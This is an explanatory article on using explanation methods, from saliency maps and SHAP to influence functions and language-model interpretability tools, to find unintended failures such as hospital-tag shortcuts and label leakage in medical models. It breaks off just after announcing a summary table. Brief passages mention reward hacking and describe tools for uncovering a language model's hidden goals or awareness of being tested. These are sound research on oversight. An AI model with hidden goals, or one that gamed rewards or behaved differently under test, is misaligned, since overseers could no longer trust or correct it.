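# Using explanation methods to find unintended failures in machine learning before deployment

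## Unintended failures and the explanations used to look for them

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Such a model can pass every test its builders set and still give harmful or wrong answers once people use it. These answers are unintended failures if they come from the data, the training, the design or the conditions of use, and not from an attacker. Engineers increasingly look for the causes of such failures, ideally before release, with explanation methods, which are procedures for showing what a model's output depends on.

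*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer who works on software that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She is given a finished model, a ResNet-50 (a widely used image-recognition network with 50 layers), for use in a hospital. She does not know that the model's prediction depends on the hospital tag, which is lettering in the corner of the image.

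### Why a good test score does not settle the matter

Developers start with a collection of inputs x, here X-rays, each with a label y, here "arthritis" or "healthy". They train the model by choosing its internal numbers, called weights θ, to minimize the total error Σ ℓ(f(x; θ), y) over the training examples. They keep part of the collection out of training as a test set, and the model's score on it estimates how well the model will do on cases it wasn't trained on. Deployment is the model's use on real cases.

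That estimate is sound only for new cases that resemble the collection. Suppose half the X-rays show arthritis, and 95% of the arthritic knees come from a hospital that prints a tag on its images, compared with 5% of the healthy ones. A model that uses only the tag will score 95% in training and about 95% on the test set, because a random split preserves the link between tag and disease in both sets. In a clinic whose machine prints no tag, the same model will classify every knee as healthy, including the arthritic ones.

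A test set is a good guard against overfitting, where a model memorises peculiarities of its training examples, but the tag is a different problem. *Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes*, a study of software that looks for harmful mutations, points out that misleading patterns in the data can raise the score on both the training set and the test set. More testing on the same collection therefore won't reveal the error.

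Psychologists encountered this problem before machine learning researchers did. Clever Hans, a horse shown to crowds in Germany in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was following involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not.

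Researchers borrowed the name "Clever Hans" for models that get right answers from the wrong cue. According to *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research*, Sturm called a system a "horse" if it only appears to solve its problem. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied "Clever Hans" to image classifiers. Pfungst tested the horse by changing the conditions and checking whether its answers stayed correct. An engineer can test a model the same way, provided she can guess which condition to change.

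### Failures with and without an attacker

In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) at Microsoft and Harvard drew up a taxonomy to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers a shared vocabulary. They call a failure intentional when an adversary tries to cause a misclassification, infer private training data or steal the algorithm. They call it unintentional when the system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome".

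They list eleven attacks and six unintended failures. Two of the failures concern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by collecting rewards: reward hacking, where the stated reward differs from what the designers wanted, and side effects, where the system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal. The other four are shifts between the tested environment and the real one, natural inputs that happen to make the model fail, common corruptions such as tilted or noisy images, and testing under unrealistic conditions. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) repeats several of these and adds ordinary software faults, such as ambiguous requirements and coding errors.

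Attacks and unintended failures can look identical from the outside. An attacker can add noise to an X-ray that changes a "normal" reading to "abnormal", and a worn-out scanner might do the same. A saboteur could also have put the hospital tag on the arthritic knees on purpose. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo et al., 2024) treats such data poisoning as one more way for a misleading cue to get into a dataset. The search differs, however, because someone defending against attack has to imagine the worst input an opponent could devise, while someone looking for unintended failures has to find what has already gone wrong.

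The 2019 list is of limited help with that second search because most of its entries describe how a running system misbehaves, not where the defect came from. "Formally correct" is also too narrow, since it excludes cases where a bug wipes a model's weights without any attack.

### Where the faults enter

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts faults by where they occur in the pipeline, the chain of steps from data to prediction. A fault can be in the training inputs and labels, in the weights θ, or in the input the model receives in use. This list should also include an earlier step, the decision about what the inputs and labels should be.

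| Step | Fault | Does an ordinary test score expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | Proxy label; input missing at prediction time | No, the test set has the same labels and inputs |
| Collecting data | Wrong labels | Partly: random errors lower the score, consistent ones may not |
| Collecting data | Leakage | No, it raises the score |
| Collecting data | Unrepresentative sample | Only if the test data come from elsewhere |
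| Collecting data | Spurious feature | Only if the test data break its link with the label |
| Training and storing the model | Frozen or reset weights | Often, if the test runs on the version that ships |
| Use | Different preprocessing; unfamiliar inputs | No, the trouble starts after the test |

Many labels taken from hospital records are wrong. Researchers often use diagnosis codes to identify which patients had a disease, but coders enter those codes for reimbursement. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a 2025 guide, warns that coders leave conditions out, overstate them, or record a diagnosis that doctors were only considering.

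Leakage occurs when information about the answer gets into a model's inputs by mistake. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, built models to predict death in hospital from diagnosis codes alone, using records of 422,534 admissions. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.976. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen one who survived; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The most predictive codes included "brain death" and "encounter for palliative care", which nearly restate the outcome. The mistake is common. Of 92 published studies that used the same family of databases to predict something within a hospital stay, 37 used codes from that stay as inputs.

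Many knee arthritis models are trained on an unrepresentative sample of X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative. This research cohort was about 79% Caucasian, and its images come from research-grade protocols that ordinary clinics do not follow. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a review from August 2026, found that only nine of the studies it covered (27%) had tested their models on independent data. These models consistently scored lower than models tested only on data from the same source as their training data.

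A design mismatch is a gap between what developers built or trained a system to do and what its users need. Ramadan's codes are an example of both leakage and design mismatch, because coders finalise them after discharge. A doctor who wants a forecast on the second day of a stay does not yet have the codes to enter, so the model's accuracy in testing does not help.

Another common mismatch is the proxy label, something easy to record that stands in for the thing of interest. A billing code for acute kidney injury is a proxy for the injury, and a blood test is a closer measure. For this reason, *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* (2024) checked codes against laboratory results for seven conditions. Preprocessing can also differ between training and use. Lapuschkin's group found a network that recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added to make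 the pictures square, and its output changed markedly when they padded the pictures differently.

A coding error can reset some of a trained network's weights to their random starting values before the network makes any predictions, or freeze some layers so that training never adjusts them. A model can also receive unfamiliar inputs without anyone making an error, such as when a clinic buys a new camera that produces a kind of image the training data never contained.

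### What makes a feature spurious

The hospital tag is a spurious feature, also called a shortcut. Such a feature goes with the label in the training data but has no dependable connection to it in the world. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish two origins of spurious features, using the task of telling waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so the link between background and bird exists in the world. If only the waterbird photographs happen to carry a photographer's signature, the link comes from how the data was gathered, as it does with the hospital tag.

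Models learn such cues because the training objective measures only whether their outputs match the labels, not how they arrive at them. Steinmann and colleagues add that training tends to favour simpler and less noisy patterns. Crisp white letters in a fixed corner are a far easier pattern to learn than slight narrowing of a joint.

X-rays contain more of these cues than one would guess. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. ZME Science reported that the networks were right 63% of the time about beans and 73% about beer, even though knees carry no record of either habit. Dartmouth Health, where some of the researchers work, attributed the results to unintended patterns in the data, and Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

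Deciding that a cue is spurious takes a judgement about the task. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, but that definition rules out some useful cues. For example, the brightness of the night and the height of the tide both depend on the moon, so either can reasonably be used to predict the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, studied 65 works and found researchers using four other standards for the cues a model should use: that they are relevant to the task, that they hold up on new data, that a human would use them, and that they do no social or ethical harm.

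The hospital tag fails all four, but other cues pass some and fail others. *SHORTKIT-ML* mentions models that detect a collapsed lung from the chest drain doctors insert to treat it. A drain may well predict a collapsed lung in any hospital, and a human might use it too, but it doesn't help detect the condition in untreated patients. So even if an explanation proved that the model uses the drain, someone with medical knowledge would still have to decide whether that is a fault.

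### Equal scores, different models

A pipeline can have none of these defects and still produce a bad model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Which of these models it returns then depends on something arbitrary, such as the random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

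Fifty ResNet-50 models, trained on the same data in the same way except for the random seed, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the photographs they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Two models one standard deviation either side of that average would score roughly 17% and 22%, and their accuracy on the original photographs would not have shown which was which.

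The effect extended beyond damaged photographs. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) reports that, in models that detect eye disease, the seed caused wider differences on images from a new type of camera than the standard test suggested.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from structural failure, in which using the misleading cue improves the score. Some skin-lesion classifiers relied on the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious spots, and training will produce models that use such a cue every time. The hospital tag could belong to either kind. If it predicts the label better than the bone does, every retrained model will rely on it. If the two predict equally well, chance determines whether a particular copy of the model depends on the tag. In that case the engineer learns little from auditing how the model was trained and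 has to examine the particular copy she was given.

### Looking inside a finished model

Some models need no separate explanation. A linear model multiplies each input feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so anyone can see from the weights which features it uses, and these are the same for every input. A shallow decision tree is about as easy to read. However, these models are restricted in form. *Investigating Explanatory Factors of Machine Learning Models for Plant Classification* notes the strong assumption of linearity that such "white-box" models make. In a deep network, the important features can change from one input to the next, and a ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, none of which means much by itself.

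Most explanation methods for such networks are therefore post hoc, meaning that engineers apply them after training to a model that nobody designed to be readable. Reading a linear model's weights means reading the model itself, whereas a post hoc explanation is a second calculation about the model and can be wrong without any change to the model.

Adebayo and colleagues examine three families of these methods, each of which would give the engineer with the knee X-rays a different kind of result. Feature attribution scores each part of the input by its importance to the output, usually in a heatmap, and should highlight the corner with the tag. A concept method measures how much the output depends on a concept that a person has named, such as "hospital tag", so it can test for the tag only if somebody thinks to name it. Training-data attribution ranks the training examples by their effect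 on a given prediction, and might return other tagged images. The engineer could also make a counterfactual edit, erasing the tag and checking whether the prediction changes. *RoentMod*, a 2026 paper on chest X-rays, lists such edits as one of the three main techniques for finding shortcuts in medical images, along with heatmaps and direct tests for a suspected shortcut.

People had understandable reasons to expect explanation methods to find unintended failures. A test score summarises a model's performance in one number, whereas a heatmap can let a radiologist see at a glance that the model is relying on an irrelevant part of the image. Checking heatmaps also takes only a few images, rather than a new dataset from another hospital. In early demonstrations, the explanation method LIME revealed that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them, and Lapuschkin and colleagues found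 one that recognised horses by a text tag in the corner of the photograph.

But in those demonstrations, the viewers could see the cue and knew what it meant. An engineer has to find an X-ray that carries the tag, get an explanation that marks it, and then recognize the mark as a sign of a defect rather than noise in the heatmap. In 2022, Adebayo's group cited several studies in which practitioners and researchers had struggled to do this.

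## How the main explanation methods are computed

Whether an explanation marks the hospital tag depends partly on how the explanation is computed. In the formulas below, the model f turns an input x into a score f(x), such as the score for "arthritis". The input has d parts, written xᵢ. Each part is the brightness of one pixel in an X-ray, or the value in one column of a table of patient records.

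### Heatmaps from gradients

The simplest feature attribution is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the score would change if pixel i became slightly brighter. Software computes the gradient for all pixels at once by working backwards through the network, much as in training, and displays the result as a heatmap, or saliency map.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how the gradient can miss an important input, using the one-input network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a common building block of networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though the input alone raised the output to 1. Similarly, the tag could make a network so sure of arthritis that brightening the letters changes nothing, and the gradient would then leave the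 tag unmarked.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, an input that stands for "nothing there", to the real input x:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the integral is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in output. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), this sum comes within 5% of the exact value.

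For pictures, the usual baseline is a black image. Any pixel that is also black in the real picture has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so its attribution is zero whatever the network does with it. The method can therefore highlight white hospital lettering but not a black marker. Paths other than the straight line are possible, but Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only the straight line always gives equal credit to interchangeable inputs with equal values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give four other sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies.

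Several other heatmap methods alter the gradient. SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the picture. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass. Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, whose coarse maps Aᵏ show where various patterns occur. It weights each map by αₖ, the average gradient of the score with respect to that map, then adds the weighted maps and keeps the positive part, ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ). In a ResNet-50 with standard-sized input, these maps have only 7 by 7 cells. Grad-CAM then enlarges the result to the size of the picture, so a small tag appears at best as a blur in one corner.

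### Attribution by removing parts of the input

Other methods don't need access to the network's interior, because they change the input and measure how the score changes. In the simplest, a counterfactual edit, the engineer erases the tag and computes f(original) − f(edited). Occlusion covers one patch at a time and computes the same difference for each, so the engineer doesn't have to guess which patch matters.

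LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, removes many parts at once. It first divides the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. It then makes thousands of copies with random pieces missing (grayed out, in a picture) and runs the model on each. Finally it fits a linear model g to the results by minimising

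Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy, z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which pieces the copy kept, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original. A cap on the number of pieces in g keeps the explanation short. The weights of g are the attribution and describe the model's behaviour only near this input. With 5,000 copies, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for an image network.

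Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The explanation listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A leaked patient number would show up in such a list too. However, LIME can only attribute a prediction to the pieces of the input it removes. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no single patch is responsible, so an explanation made of patches cannot show the cause. The effect of an X-ray machine that makes every image slightly brighter would be just as hard to find.

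SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Imagine revealing the features to the model one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in the score when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order:

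φᵢ = Σ (|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's expected score when only those features are known. Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given v, this is the only additive attribution in which the attributions add up to the score, absent features get zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes to depend on it as much or more. Thirty features form more than a billion sets, so programs use a sample of them. Kernel SHAP does this by running LIME's regression with a weighting that favours copies that keep almost all or almost none of the features.

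Shapley values and integrated gradients can differ even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that returns the smaller of two features, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input. The first feature is always the smaller along that line, so it gets all the credit. Shapley values average over both orders of changing the features from their baseline values to their input values. In each order, the feature changed second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each feature gets half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

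### One attribution worked by hand

For a linear model, all of these calculations reduce to multiplication. Suppose a model scores knees for arthritis from three inputs: whether the image has a hospital tag (0 or 1), how many millimetres the joint space has narrowed, and the patient's age in decades.

f = 3 × tag + 1 × narrowing + 0.5 × age − 4

A 70-year-old has a tagged X-ray and 0.5 mm of narrowing, so the score is 3 + 0.5 + 3.5 − 4 = 3. In the training data, half the X-rays are tagged, the average narrowing is 1 mm and the average age is 60, so the average score is 1.5 + 1 + 3 − 4 = 1.5.

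For a linear model, integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gives each feature a score equal to its weight times its value. If the features are independent, SHAP instead multiplies the weight by the difference between the feature's value and its average, wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ).

| | Tag | Narrowing | Age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the weight) | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | |
| Patient's value | 1 | 0.5 | 7 | |
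| Training average | 0.5 | 1 | 6 | |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 7 |
| SHAP | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Both totals are correct. The first is the difference between f(0, 0, 0) = −4 and 3, and the second is the difference between the average score of 1.5 and 3. Lundberg and Lee give the constant, here −4, as SHAP's starting point, but the sum is then correct only if every feature averages zero. The features rank differently under the two baselines. Age ranks first under the zero baseline because the patient is being compared with a newborn. When the comparison is with the average patient, the tag ranks first by a wide margin, and the narrowing counts against arthritis because this knee has less of it than average.

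For an untagged X-ray of the same patient, integrated gradients would give the tag an attribution of 0 and SHAP would give it −1.5. An engineer who used the zero baseline and looked only at untagged images would find no sign that the model uses the tag.

SHAP also needs a rule for computing the model's expected output when some features are unknown. One common rule fills in the unknown features with values from other patients, regardless of what is already known. Another uses only patients who match the known features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two rules agree only when the features are independent. Suppose the model uses only the tag, with weight 3, and the table also has a hospital column that always matches the tag. Under the first rule, the tag gets 1.5 and the hospital gets 0. Under the second, each gets 0.75 because knowing the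 hospital reveals the tag, even though the model never uses the hospital column.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the score at the output and shares it out among the neurons of the layer below, then among those of the layer below that, until it reaches the pixels. If neuron j has activity aⱼ and feeds neuron k through a connection of weight wⱼₖ, the basic rule is

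Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ) × Rₖ

where R is the relevance of a neuron. For example, if a neuron with relevance 2 receives contributions of 3 and 1 from two neurons below it, they get 1.5 and 0.5. The total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from constants in the network and a small number ε that programmers add to the denominator to avoid dividing by almost nothing. In the finished heatmap, red areas usually count towards the class and blue areas against it.

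LRP depends on a network's internal structure, so two networks that give identical outputs for every input can receive different heatmaps. Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as a defect. Sarpong and Commey note that in ReLU networks without bias terms, the ε version of LRP gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input.

Sarpong and Commey trace most disagreements among attribution methods to choices that users rarely see: the baseline, the path from it to the input, how features are removed, which inputs count as nearby, and the quantity passed down the layers. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relation. All of these methods can in principle expose a leaked or spurious feature that occupies its own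 column, word or place in an image. Whether a high score implies a real link between the feature and the label is a separate, theoretical question.

### Testing for a named concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which gives one number for a whole class of images. To test for the tag, the engineer collects a few dozen pictures that show hospital lettering and a set of random pictures that don't. She runs both sets through the network up to some layer and records the activations, which are the numbers that layer's neurons produce. She then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the side with lettering.

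Next, she takes each arthritic X-ray and computes how the arthritis score would change if its activations moved slightly in that direction:

S = ∇h(a) · v

where a is the image's activations and h is the rest of the network, from that layer to the score. In a layer with two neurons, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (2, −1), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so more lettering would raise the score. The TCAV score is the fraction of images in the class for which S is positive. If that holds for 90 of 100 arthritic X-rays, the score is 0.9.

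Any two sets of pictures produce some direction, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with fresh random pictures, and accept the concept only if the scores differ consistently from 0.5 in a t-test. The score counts the sign of each effect but ignores its size, so a tag that barely affects the output can score as high as one that determines it. The direction can also represent something other than the intended concept. For example, if all the lettering pictures came from a brighter scanner, v might represent brightness. One check is to sort other pictures by how closely they match v. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a direction for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes.

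TCAV is better than heatmaps for studying cues without a location, such as brightness or a sepia tint, because example pictures are enough to define a concept.

### Tracing a prediction to the training data

To find out how much one training example matters, an engineer could delete it, retrain the model and compare. For thousands of examples this takes far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics that estimates the result without retraining. For a training example z and a test case t, the influence is

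I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, the model's error on one example. The gradient ∇L(z) measures how the loss on z changes as the model's weights change, and it is large when the model fits z badly. H, the Hessian, is a matrix of second derivatives that measures how sharply the loss over the whole training set rises as the weights move away from their trained values in each direction. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse of H makes the estimated effect of z larger in directions where that rise is small. The term ∇L(t) converts the resulting change in the weights into a change in loss on the test case t. Deleting z changes that loss by roughly −I(z, t)/n, where n is the number of training examples.

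A negative influence therefore means that z helped with the test case. Some papers reverse the sign. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence.

Influence is well suited to finding mislabelled examples, as a small model shows. Suppose ten identical healthy knees are labelled 0 for healthy, except for one labelled 1 for arthritic by mistake. The model is a single number θ with loss ½(θ − y)², so training sets θ to the average label, 0.1, and H is 1. The influence of an example on its own loss has size (θ − y)², which is 0.81 for the wrong label and 0.01 for each of the others, so the mislabelled knee ranks first. The formula predicts that deleting it will lower θ by 0.09, while the true change is 0.1. Koh and Liang used this self-influence to decide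 which emails in a spam dataset a person should check first. The method depends on wrong labels being exceptions. If a hospital mislabels every knee of a certain type, the model fits those labels easily, and none of them has unusually high self-influence.

Influence can also reveal an unrepresentative sample. Koh and Liang took records of diabetic patients in which 3 of 24 children had returned to hospital, and removed 20 of the children who had not, so that 3 of the remaining 4 had returned. A model trained on these records wrongly predicted that many other children would return. The weight on the "child" feature did not stand out, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights. But when they measured how much each training record influenced one of the wrong predictions, the four children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

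The derivation assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, but a deep network's loss isn't bowl-shaped. Koh and Liang add a small constant to H so that the calculation still works. On a small image network, their estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of real retraining. For a ResNet-50, H would have 25 million rows and as many columns, so programs compute only its product with a vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys alternatives, including TracIn, which doesn't use H. TracIn saves copies of the model during training, multiplies the learning rate by ∇L(z) · ∇L(t) for each copy, and adds up the results.

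If thousands of training images carry the hospital tag, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, so each has a small influence even though together they caused the fault. Koh and Liang left the effect of a whole group, such as all the patients from one hospital, as an open question.

### Sorting many explanations or errors

Looking through heatmaps one at a time is slow, and a rare shortcut may not appear among the first hundred. Lapuschkin's group designed SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis) to sort them automatically. It computes an LRP heatmap for every image of a class, shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size, and links each one to those most similar to it. Spectral clustering then uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from these links to find groups with many links inside them and few between them. The number of eigenvalues near zero, before a clear jump, suggests how many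 separate groups there are. A person then looks at a few images from each group.

SpRAy does not require users to guess the shortcut beforehand, but it compares shrunken heatmaps position by position. Heatmaps that highlight a tag in the same corner of every image should therefore form a tight group, while those that highlight a chest drain, which lies in a different place in each patient, may be scattered among many groups.

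Barlow, from *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2021), groups errors instead of explanations. It starts with labelled images and a record of which ones the model got wrong. A second network, trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input, converts each image into a list of features. Singla and colleagues chose this kind of network because its features tend to match patterns people can see. Barlow keeps the features that carry the most information about whether the model fails, and fits a shallow decision tree that predicts failure from them. Each branch of the tree describes a group of images with its own error rate. A person then names each feature in the branch after looking at the images where that feature is strongest, shown with heatmaps.

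The model from the first section used only the tag, which 95% of the arthritic knees in the data had, so it misses 5% of arthritic knees overall. If one of Barlow's features responds to white lettering, the tree could separate out the arthritic knees with little lettering, and the error rate in that group would be 100%. If all the arthritic knees in the data had the tag, the model would make no such errors for Barlow to group, and Barlow could not reveal the model's reliance on the tag.

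### Models built to be readable

An additive model replaces the fixed weights of a linear model with curves:

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

β₀ is a constant, each fᵢ is a curve for one feature, each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of features, and g converts a probability into a scale on which the contributions can add up. Generalized additive models have only the single-feature curves. Explainable Boosting Machines also include a limited number of pairs.

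Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, used such a machine to find overshooting tops, domes of cloud associated with severe weather, in satellite images. Each of its curves is a series of steps that works as a lookup table. The program finds the score for each input value, adds up the scores and converts the total to a probability. A person can plot every curve, notice one that contradicts what meteorologists know, and change the scores without retraining. However, the method requires more preparation and is sometimes less accurate. The machine accepts only single numbers as inputs, so the researchers first had to compute measures such as cloud texture from the images. An additive model with a "tag present" column would show its reliance on the tag as an obvious step in a curve, but a raw X-ray has no such column. Someone would have to think of adding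 it, or choose measurements that exclude the corner containing the tag.

Concept bottleneck models bring some of this readability to images. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, describe them as two functions applied in sequence. The first, φ, turns an image into scores for a set of concepts. The second, h, usually a linear layer with few non-zero weights, turns those scores into a label, so the prediction is h(φ(x)). Some versions learn their concepts from human-supplied labels. Others discover concepts from data, so their concepts can include an unexpected shortcut. These versions present each concept as a set of typical image patches or a short text description.

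An expert who sees that a bird classifier uses "beach" can delete the concept, but that may not fix the model. The remaining concepts may still encode some of the background, a problem known as concept leakage, or the model may have relied on "beach" so much that it performs badly without it. Enouen and Galhotra therefore retrain the model after the deletion. They give more weight to training images that break the usual pairing of bird and background, such as a waterbird on grass, and less to those that follow it, such as a waterbird on a beach. Concept leakage also makes the list of concepts less useful for finding shortcuts, because a concept whose name looks harmless may encode part of one.

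### Language models

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a long list of activations for each one. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a list of activations h as a much longer list of features z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original from it:

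z = ReLU(Wh + b), ĥ = Dz + c

Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises many active features. Each column of D is one feature's direction in the model's activity. Other versions keep only the few largest features and set the rest to zero. The largest autoencoder in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* has 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4 activations over 40 billion tokens.

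The features have no labels. People can label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and guessing what they have in common, but they can't do this for millions of features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents software that uses a language model to write the descriptions, along with ways to score them. An engineer can test whether a feature affects a prediction by setting it to zero and rerunning the model. For example, if a classifier of newsgroup posts relied on message headers, a "message header" feature might have a large effect. However, such a feature may not exist. Barez and colleagues list the known problems of these autoencoders, which include features that never activate, duplicates, broad features that split into narrow ones, and features that change when the training is repeated with another random seed.

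Activation oracles answer questions directly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as part of their input. The question contains placeholder tokens, and at each one the software adds an activation vector v to the oracle's own activations h, scaled to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The oracle learns from about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about hidden instructions the other model was following, answering yes-or-no questions such as whether a review is positive, and predicting the words just before or after the passage the activations came from. The engineer can then ask it something new, such as what a model's hidden goal is. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that the answers can be hard to judge because an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from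 the activations and answer from that alone, as any reader of the text could.

Natural-language autoencoders explain activations in text without needing a question or a set of known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the language model. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a few paragraphs of text, and the reconstructor, AR, turns the text back into an activation. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, ‖h − AR(text)‖². The verbalizer learns through reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a closer reconstruction. Both copies first train on summaries of the preceding text, because otherwise the verbalizer produces nonsense. The verbalizer's text preserves about 30 to 40% of the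 variation in the activations after this first step, and 60 to 80% after full training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language well before the model produced any of it. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

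But nothing in the training objective requires the text to be true. The descriptions often invent details, such as naming a king whom the passage never mentions. False statements about the model's reasoning are harder to check than false statements about a passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions mentioned being tested less often when test prompts were made more realistic, and concluded that the method detects a model's awareness of tests. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that activity representing "this prompt looks artificial" would change in the same way, even if the model had no belief about a test. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) instead checks descriptions against known facts, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*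 (2026) also explains that the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so covering every token of a long conversation is impractical.

### Which faults each method could show

The table shows which sources of failure from the first section each method could reveal. "Yes" means the fault would be visible in the output if someone examined a suitable example and recognised what it showed. "Partly" means only some forms of the fault would appear, or the output would look odd without identifying the cause. These entries are based on how the methods work, and measured success can be much lower.

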